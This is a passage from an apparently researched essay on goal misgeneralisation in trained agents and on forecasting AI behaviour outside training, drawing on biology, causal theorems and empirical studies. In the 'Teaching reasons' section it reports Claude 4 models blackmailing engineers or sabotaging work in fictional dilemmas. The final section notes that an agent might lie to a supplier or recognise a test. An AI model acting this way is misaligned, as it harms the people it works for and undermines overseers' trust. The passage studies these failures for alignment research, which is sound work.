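A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has only a habit of moving right and a set of habits for dealing with obstacles, and that calling the combination a goal adds nothing. The agent's behaviour at the passable wall supports this view. It carried on past the place where the coin had always been, so its behaviour is better described as moving in a direction than as heading for a destination.

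The objection is weaker for the cheese maze. The maze generator leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so reaching the upper right corner often requires going left or down first. An agent that only preferred to move up and right would get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, as we would expect if it were heading for the corner, but not if it only preferred certain directions. CoinRun needs a similar test, with levels where the agent has to go a long way left before it can go right.

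Langosco and colleagues also made the comparison formally, using a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated the probability of a path if the policy were an agent heading for some square, averaged over all possible squares. They also calculated its probability if the policy were a "device" with a fixed response to whatever was directly in front of it, averaged over all such devices. For a path to the goal's old position, the natural logarithm of the probability was −14.1 under the agent explanation and −30 under the device explanation. The path was therefore about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable under the agent explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random, the device explanation was about 14 times as probable.

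The researchers generated these paths by formula, so the result shows that the method can detect a goal when there is one, not that the CoinRun agent has one. The devices were also very simple, and a heuristic that used its position on the grid could have matched the path to the old goal just as well.

A goal and a set of heuristics can therefore both explain the same behaviour. In Dennett's sense, a set of heuristics can have a goal if assuming one helps to predict its behaviour, as it does in the cheese maze. To predict what the agent will do at a locked gate, we would also need to know whether it searches.

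### Evolutionary traps

Animals can also pursue the wrong thing competently. In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, a change in the environment causes a once-reliable cue to lead animals into harmful choices. In 1998, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics described mayflies that mated above dry asphalt roads and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs could not survive.

Mayflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised light, in which the waves vibrate mostly in one plane. Water reflects light of this kind, and so does asphalt. Darker, smoother roads polarised the light more strongly and attracted more mayflies.

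The mayflies flew, mated and laid eggs as they would have done over a stream, so their abilities were intact and only the target was wrong. Polarised light played the same role for them as the colour red did for the agent that pursued red things. The mayflies also illustrate the risk that an animal will prefer an imitation that gives a stronger signal than the real thing, even when both are available.

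None of this requires search, which fits the view that a heuristic is enough to produce goal misgeneralisation. Natural selection continues, so a population may slowly evolve out of a trap, but a model with frozen weights will make the same choice until someone retrains it.

### Whether human evolution is evidence about AI goals

Writers on AI risk more often make the comparison with humans. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, cite people who choose not to have children. Langosco and colleagues make a mild version of the comparison, noting that people tend to care more about food or love than about their number of descendants.

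*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the comparison between human evolution and goal misgeneralisation. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it aligned. Pope's main objection is that human brains, unlike frozen policies, learn throughout life, so someone born today has trained in today's environment. Modern people and their distant ancestors are therefore the products of two different training runs, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns one trained system in two environments.

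Pope also argues that evolution is an unusual kind of training. A brain that updates twice per second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Evolution could therefore influence people's values only indirectly, through the brain's starting design and its reward signals. AI developers adjust a model's weights directly and can check its behaviour during training.

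His argument is strong for values that people learn but weaker for responses that learning hardly changes. An adult mayfly lives for a few hours or days and has little chance to learn what water is. Its attraction to asphalt is therefore close to a case of one trained system in two environments, and a better parallel to the CoinRun agent than human values are.

Another objection is that genetic fitness was never a fixed target. It measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and selection can reverse. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote may do well in one period and lose out in the next to bacteria that make neither. If evolution had no consistent target, people cannot have departed from it. An AI developer, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training, such as winning at Go.

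Defenders of the comparison reply that it requires only that a drive which once had one result now has another, not that there is a single target. Some human drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, determine very little about how people satisfy them, so people work out the method by reasoning. The same drives that led people to test which plants were edible later led them to eradicate smallpox. Here again, people pursue a fairly fixed end by flexible means, so their behaviour can change dramatically while their motives stay the same.

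Critics answer that our ancestors would have understood the wish to end a disease, so new behaviour of this kind is not necessarily alarming. Both sides can accept that behaviour may depart from what training rewarded by some unknown amount, and much of the disagreement is about whether human history shows that the departure will be catastrophic by default. One species, trained by a very different method, is weak evidence for that stronger claim. Experiments on trained agents directly support the weaker claim, so it no longer depends on the analogy.

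### Training where the goals differ

If goal misgeneralisation comes from situations that training left out, one remedy is to put them in. Random variation is inefficient when the informative situations are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead train an agent against an adversary that looks for situations where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. They measure this by regret,

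G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Training then seeks the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%. An agent that always goes to the corner scores perfectly in the 99%, but scores 0 instead of a possible 0.8 in the rest. Its average regret is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If ordinary training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this agent. An adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which would raise the regret to 0.8, so training would have to continue.

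Regret is zero when no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises it avoids mazes where the cheese is walled off. An adversary that looked only for low scores would be less useful, because it could choose those mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its score stays within that margin of the best possible after any shift among the levels the adversary can use. They tested practical versions of minimax-regret training in three grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of levels distinguished the real goal from the substitute; in the third, the threshold was about 1%. The best adversary, which edited levels and knew the highest possible score in each, prevented the failure in all three worlds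 even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

In practice, a developer would have to estimate the highest possible score. When the estimate was the best score the agent had achieved in a level, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The agent rarely opened many chests by chance in the informative levels, so the estimate understated its regret there.

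The method also needs a way to create informative levels and a reward that is correct in them. If no level separates the cheese from the corner, and the adversary's edits cannot create one that does, training does not reward the agent for learning the difference. Developers can list the features of a game level and vary each one, but nobody has a complete list of the features to vary for a language model in ordinary use.

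### Teaching reasons and drilling responses

Anthropic faced a related problem in 2025, when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this. The obvious method was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They also tried training on responses that explained the AI's values, and on a data set in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

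| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More test-like dilemmas, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A model that behaves well in the test may not behave well elsewhere, so the researchers also ran automated audits in other kinds of situation. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour in these audits. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result, although its training was much less like the original test.

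Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. When the advice data was made, an AI rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. The misalignment rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it, which supports their conclusion and shows that advice alone was not enough.

However, reasons may not be the whole explanation, because the larger set of test-like dilemmas also included them and did not improve the audits. How much the training differed from the test may also have mattered. When every training example is the same type of dilemma, "act well" and "act well in scenes like this" fit the data equally well. A model that learned about good conduct from advice to users cannot pass the test by recognising the scene.

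The original misbehaviour may not have been goal misgeneralisation. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover tool use. They think that when the model had tools to use, it fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, so part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the name. In another experiment, further training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

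Targeted training sometimes carries over to settings it was not designed for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

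Anthropic's overall judgement remains pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an experienced team's opinion, not a measured rate. It is compatible with the more encouraging results because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and no benchmark covers a feature of training that nobody has thought to vary.

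## Forecasting behaviour outside the training distribution

Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet, so they sometimes have to predict its behaviour from what it did elsewhere. One way is to measure a reaction norm and extend the curve beyond the last measurement. Another is to infer the model's goal and beliefs, then work out which action would best achieve that goal in the new situation, given those beliefs. "Belief" here means an assumption about the world that helps an observer predict what a system will do, much as Dennett uses "goal".

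### Extending a curve and inferring a goal

The thermostat and the heater with a stored table show how the two forecasts can differ. When someone opens a window on a 0 °C day, the curve of output against outdoor temperature still gives 2 kilowatts, which is right for the heater with the table. Assuming that the goal is a room at 20 °C gives 4 kilowatts, which is right for the thermostat. On a −20 °C day with the window shut, both methods give 4 kilowatts, and both are wrong if the heater can supply at most 3.

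Extrapolating a measured response curve requires no theory of what the system is for. It assumes that the curve keeps its shape outside the measured range and that any variable it leaves out either stays the same or has no effect. These assumptions are most plausible when the system relies on a heuristic and the new input contains a slightly stronger or weaker version of a familiar cue.

Forecasting from an inferred goal works well for an optimiser with an accurate world model. This method can predict actions absent from the earlier data, such as going left to pull a lever that opens a gate. But the observer must be right about the system's goal, its beliefs in the new situation, and its ability to find and take the best action. A wrong guess about the goal can make the forecast wrong even after a small change, such as a new door colour. A network may also plan well and then act on something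 else, as Leela did in the forgotten puzzles.

Biologists have a notation that distinguishes the two forecasts. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) uses b for the slope of an organism's reaction norm and B for the slope of the best response. Suppose that each degree of warming makes a bird's food supply peak three days earlier (B), but the birds lay only two days earlier (b). After four degrees of warming, the birds lay eight days earlier. A forecast that extends their reaction norm gives that figure, while one that assumes they aim to match the food peak gives 12 days.

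In Chevin and colleagues' model, populations survive faster environmental change when the slope b is closer to the slope B, provided that plasticity itself does not reduce fitness. A gap between the slopes helps a forecaster see which prediction fits better. If b equals B throughout the familiar range, the data support both methods equally, and the forecaster needs another kind of test.

### How organisms respond to novel environments

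Extrapolated curves have an uneven record in biology. The review *Developmental plasticity* warns, much as Voelkl and Würbel did, that responses to novel environments may generally be disadvantageous. *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* describes a further theoretical prediction that genotypes should differ more in how well they cope once plasticity becomes maladaptive. Similarly, Draghi (2019) notes in *Phenotypic variability can promote the evolution of adaptive plasticity* that a novel environment can reveal hidden variation in reaction norms.

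A plastic response can move a trait in the right direction and still be maladaptive because it overshoots. In *Plasticity, selection, and the potential for adaptation in newly established populations*, Ghalambor, Handelsman and Ruell distinguish cogradient plasticity, which moves a trait in the direction that selection favours, from countergradient plasticity, which deviates from that direction. A meta-analysis, *Plasticity leaves a phenotypic signature during local adaptation*, compared plastic responses to a foreign environment with the traits of populations that had adapted to it. The responses sometimes overshot but rarely went in the opposite direction, and the exceptions involved the timing of events such as flowering. Studies of gene activity, by contrast, have often found that plasticity and evolution cause changes in opposite directions.

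The meta-analysis tested populations in environments that were foreign to them but habitable for another population of the same kind, so the encouraging result may not extend to more extreme changes. None of these biologists discusses trained models. If models behave similarly, the direction of a measured response will be easier to forecast reliably than its size, at least for moderate shifts.

### What behaviour in training can rule out

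*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can predict an AI's behaviour outside training by inferring its beliefs, under very favourable conditions. The observer knows the AI's goal, which is to maximise the average of an outcome Y that lies between 0 and 1, and has unlimited data on the AI's decisions and their results in training. The AI always takes the decision it expects to be best. It is also "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.

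Someone then fixes a feature of the environment, Z, at the value z, overriding whatever determined it in training. To choose well, the AI needs a model of what this intervention will do. Bellot and colleagues represent its beliefs as a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. They make no claim about how the AI stores these beliefs. The observer cannot see the AI's causal model, so they have to consider every causal model that fits the training data.

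For decisions d and d*, the AI's preference gap in a context c is

Δ = E[Y | Z fixed at z, d, c] − E[Y | Z fixed at z, d*, c],

where both expectations come from the AI's own causal model. If Δ is positive, the AI prefers d. The AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it is not the best in any causal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if one decision is the best in all of them. With only two decisions, ruling out one settles the other, so the definitions coincide.

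The main theorem gives an exact condition: the observer can rule out d* if some other decision, at its worst, is still better than d* at its best. To write this in symbols, let p(d) be the proportion of training cases with Z = z when the AI takes decision d. Let q(d) be the proportion with both Z = z and context c, and y(d) the average outcome in those cases. The AI is weakly predictable if and only if, for some d and d*,

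y(d)q(d) / [q(d) + 1 − p(d)] − [y(d*)q(d*) + 1 − p(d*)] / [q(d*) + 1 − p(d*)] > 0.

The quantity 1 − p is the proportion of cases where Z had a value other than z in training. Nobody has seen how those cases turn out once Z is z. The first fraction is calculated as if they all go badly under d, and the second as if they all go well under d*.

### The medical example

In an example from the paper, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients' blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient, which the AI cannot tell apart. The task is to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table gives two causal models the AI might have, with each patient's result under treatment 0 followed by the result under treatment 1.

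| Patient type | Z in training | Does well in training | Does well with Z set to 1, causal model 1 | Does well with Z set to 1, causal model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| **All** | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

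Both causal models reproduce the training data perfectly. They also match on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug does not change. They differ on the other three types, and so lead to opposite treatment recommendations.

When the context includes every patient, q equals p and both denominators become 1. Here p is 0.4, and among patients with Z = 1 in training, everyone does well with treatment 1 and half do well with treatment 0. The smallest possible preference gaps are

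treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both numbers are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The observer knows the AI's goal, and the AI's predictions in training are perfect, but its choice depends on its beliefs about events that never occurred in training.

Prediction is easier when Z = 1 is more common in training, because fewer cases remain unseen. If the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stay at 100% and 50%, the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.5p − (1 − p), where p is the share of patients with Z = 1. This gap is −0.1 at p = 0.6 and 0.05 at p = 0.7. When p is above two thirds, the gap is always positive, so the observer can be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1.

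Provided that the treatment does not affect Z, p would have to be above one half even if the treatment always worked and the alternative never did. If Z = 1 never occurred in training, the bound would be −1, the lowest possible value, so the theorem rules nothing out for situations that are truly out of distribution.

Prediction is also harder in narrow contexts. Suppose that p is 0.9 and the observer wants a forecast only for patients with a fever. If half of all patients with Z = 1 have a fever, the smallest possible gap is (0.45 × 0.5 − 0.1)/0.55 = 0.23, so treatment 1 is certain. If only a tenth do, the smallest possible gap is (0.09 × 0.5 − 0.1)/0.19 = −0.29, and treatment 1 is no longer certain, because the unseen patients could outweigh the few recorded ones with a fever.

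### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems are less convenient than this one. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the two bounds for the medical AI under several changes.

| Change | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's predictions in training may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a substitute for Y that is at least 90% likely to be 1 whenever Y is 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
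| The AI moves to a population where 90% of patients, not 40%, have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |

In the third row, which concerns goal misgeneralisation, the observer can infer nothing without some assumption about how the substitute relates to Y. The bounds in the last row are conservative, so the AI might be more predictable than they imply. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no observer can rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

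Data from several environments can narrow the bounds, especially if experimenters have already fixed some of the relevant features there. Knowledge of causal structure can also narrow them. If the AI could rule out any hidden factor affecting both blood pressure and recovery, it would predict that the drug gives the success rates already recorded for Z = 1, and would choose treatment 1.

These are worst-case limits. They account for every causal model that fits the data, however contrived, but training may favour simple ones, so a forecaster might often guess correctly without any guarantee. The theory also excludes what the AI says about its beliefs, and it assumes a system without feedback loops, which rules out many long tasks. It covers only observers who watch the AI, not those who can gather more evidence by testing it with the second drug or examining its internal representations.

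### When an agent must have a world model

A forecaster could narrow the possibilities by showing that the AI's beliefs about interventions must be accurate. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent's beliefs must be accurate in this way if it chooses well after a wide enough range of changes. They assume that the agent has one known goal and makes a decision that does not alter the environment, such as classifying an image. They also assume that it knows what has changed and chooses optimally after every local intervention (a change to one variable that does not depend on the values of the others) and every random mixture of these. In almost all such tasks, the agent's choices then determine the full causal model of everything that affects its goal.

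The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden valve is open, and knows that someone has forced it open with probability m and otherwise left it alone. If the agent switches from betting "closed" to betting "open" at m = 0.375, the valve must be equally likely to be open or closed at that value. Its chance of being open when left alone, r, therefore satisfies 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, which gives r = 0.2. An observer could work this out from the agent's bets without seeing the valve. For agents that are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

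Competence across goals has a similar consequence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a fixed, fully visible environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Someone gives it goals that are sequences of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

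√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An observer recovers these probabilities by letting the agent choose between goals, such as making a machine start at most three times in ten attempts or making it start more than three times. The agent's first move shows which goal it expects to be easier.

With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.053 for goals of 201 steps. But if P = 0.01, the error at 51 steps can reach 0.021, about twice the true probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action.

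Experiments tested the idea in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the proof to less general agents and to environments that the agent cannot fully see.

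These theorems establish less about whether a model is an optimiser or a set of heuristics than their titles suggest, because they concern what information the policy contains, not how the network uses it. An enormous lookup table with a good move for every goal would satisfy the assumptions, and so "contain" a world model, without doing any planning. The theorems also assume that the observer already knows the goal, so they cannot show whether an agent's goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand wall.

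The theorems mostly don't cover narrow agents. The CoinRun agent pursued one target in one kind of level, and the theorems don't imply that it knows what a lever does. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much. An agent that can reach many goals may also still fail in altered environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach every goal in its usual surroundings without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It would need to know this once someone intervened on one of them, which is the situation the medical AI faces.

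### Forecasts checked against behaviour

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. They used a model's behaviour in five to ten calibration scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others, with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70. An R² of 0.51 means that a typical error was about 30% smaller than if they had always guessed the average. That is useful for so few observations, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

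The models also cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other's choices would match their own. They were therefore responding to the expected match, not to the label "copy". A forecaster who had noticed only that models cooperate with copies would have extrapolated from the wrong variable. Model families responded to the same "rationality" instruction in opposite ways, so one family's reaction norm can be a poor guide to another's.

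*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how well a model's beliefs predict its answers. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for a probability or a decision. They summarised a model's answers to some of these prompts with a single number z, its degree of belief, and used z to predict its answers to the others.

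To predict decisions under new instructions, they used

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β(ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[τ/(1 − τ)]),

where P is the chance that the model acts and τ is the probability above which its instructions tell it to act. Suppose a bet wins four points if a player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability is above 20%, so τ = 0.2. For a model with z = 0.3, α = 0 and β = 2, the formula gives a 75% chance of accepting. If the bet wins only two points, τ is one third and the chance falls to 42%.

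For the most capable models, such forecasts remained accurate on wordings and subject areas not used to fit the formula, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models were much less predictable. Some, for example, required a higher probability when the same decision appeared as a bet. In the most capable models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

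This success does not contradict the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved. Smolin and Wilder measured a model's belief about each new case by asking about that case, whereas the observer of the medical AI had only training data. The prompts also stated the goal, so the study shows that capable models act consistently on their beliefs when told what to aim for. It does not test whether anyone can infer a goal that the model has not been given. Every decision was a single choice, and behaviour on long tasks may be less consistent.

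Written reasoning adds another source of forecasting error. Two models reasoned about the same case several times, and about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which reasoning they happened to write. Knowing the weights and the question was therefore not enough to forecast a single run precisely.

In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated an agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' results. When the researchers grouped the estimates by size, predicted and actual rates differed by an average of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the gap was largest when the agent being forecast was better than all those shown, so the models had to extrapolate beyond the results they were given.

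Rare behaviour can also be hard to forecast, even without distribution shift. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a misaligned choice, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, while a million prompts from real users would include about 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability of the bad answer to each prompt, which reveals near misses that counting bad answers would not. It reports successful forecasts for non-adversarial use. The method extrapolates to a larger sample of similar prompts, so it would not predict behaviour in a new kind of situation.

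### A worked forecast for one agent

Suppose a language-model agent books deliveries for a shop and has been told to keep total costs low. Standard delivery is late 10% of the time. Express is always on time but costs £20 more. A rail strike is about to make 40% of standard deliveries late, and the agent has never dealt with a strike. Its developers want to know how often it will choose express during the strike when a late delivery would cost £100.

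1. **Write down rival policies.** The agent might compare expected costs. It might respond only to the size of the possible loss. Or it might have learned from text that strikes call for express delivery.

2. **Choose environments that separate the cues.** The developers test losses of £50, £100, £200, £400 and £800, each with and without the word "urgent", which in real orders tends to accompany large losses. They run each of the ten combinations 100 times from a fresh prompt, which keeps the standard error at or below five percentage points. Suppose "urgent" makes no difference, and the agent chooses express in 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of runs as the loss rises.

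3. **Fit the curve and look for what it cannot settle.** With L for the loss in pounds, these rates fit

   P(express) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 log₂(L/200))).

   An agent that compares costs should be undecided at £200, because 10% of £200 is the £20 that express costs. With s for the chance of a late delivery, its formula is

   P(express) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 log₂(sL/20))).

   The formulas are identical when s is 0.1, so further tests in ordinary weeks would not help.

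4. **Measure the agent's beliefs.** In separate runs, the developers describe the strike and ask how likely each kind of delivery is to be late. If the agent answers 25% for standard delivery instead of 40%, the second formula gives 66% for a £100 order, not 88%. A forecast that used the true figure would then fail even if the agent does compare costs.

5. **Find tests on which the rivals disagree.** Roadworks that make 20% of standard deliveries late are a smaller change than the strike. A strike that delays express just as often removes the reason to pay for it.

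| Situation, with a £100 loss if late | Responds to size of loss | Strikes call for express | Compares expected costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Roadworks, 20% of standard deliveries late | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Strike, 40% of standard deliveries late | 12% | High | 88% |
| Strike, 40% of both kinds late | 12% | High | Near 0% |

6. **Fix the forecast before running the final test.** Suppose the agent chooses express in 47 of 100 runs with roadworks and gives accurate answers about the strike. The developers predict that it will choose express in 75 to 97 of 100 strike runs. Chance alone would give a range of about 82 to 94, and they widen it because the formula may be slightly wrong. They also predict at most five choices of express in 100 runs when the strike delays both kinds of delivery.

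7. **State what would refute it.** A result below 75 in the ordinary strike would count against the formula, and one near 12 would suggest that the agent responds only to the size of the loss. If it often pays for express when both kinds are late, it is not comparing costs in the way the developers assumed, even if the other prediction was right.

The developers also have to be clear about what is new in the final test. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) fixed its forecasting methods before collecting longer simulations, and notes that new starting conditions for the same questions do not test generalisation to new questions. Likewise, 100 more orders during the same strike would make the estimate more precise, but would not show how the agent handles a flood.

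The forecast covers losses and delays close to those in the tests. It does not cover a strike in which the cheapest option is to lie to a supplier, because the agent's instructions about cost never conflicted with anything else in the tests. The agent may also recognise the simulated strike as a test, so the developers should check the forecast against real orders when the strike begins. If the forecast is wrong, they can revise the formula, but they will need to test the new version on a different disruption because they will have used the strike to write it.
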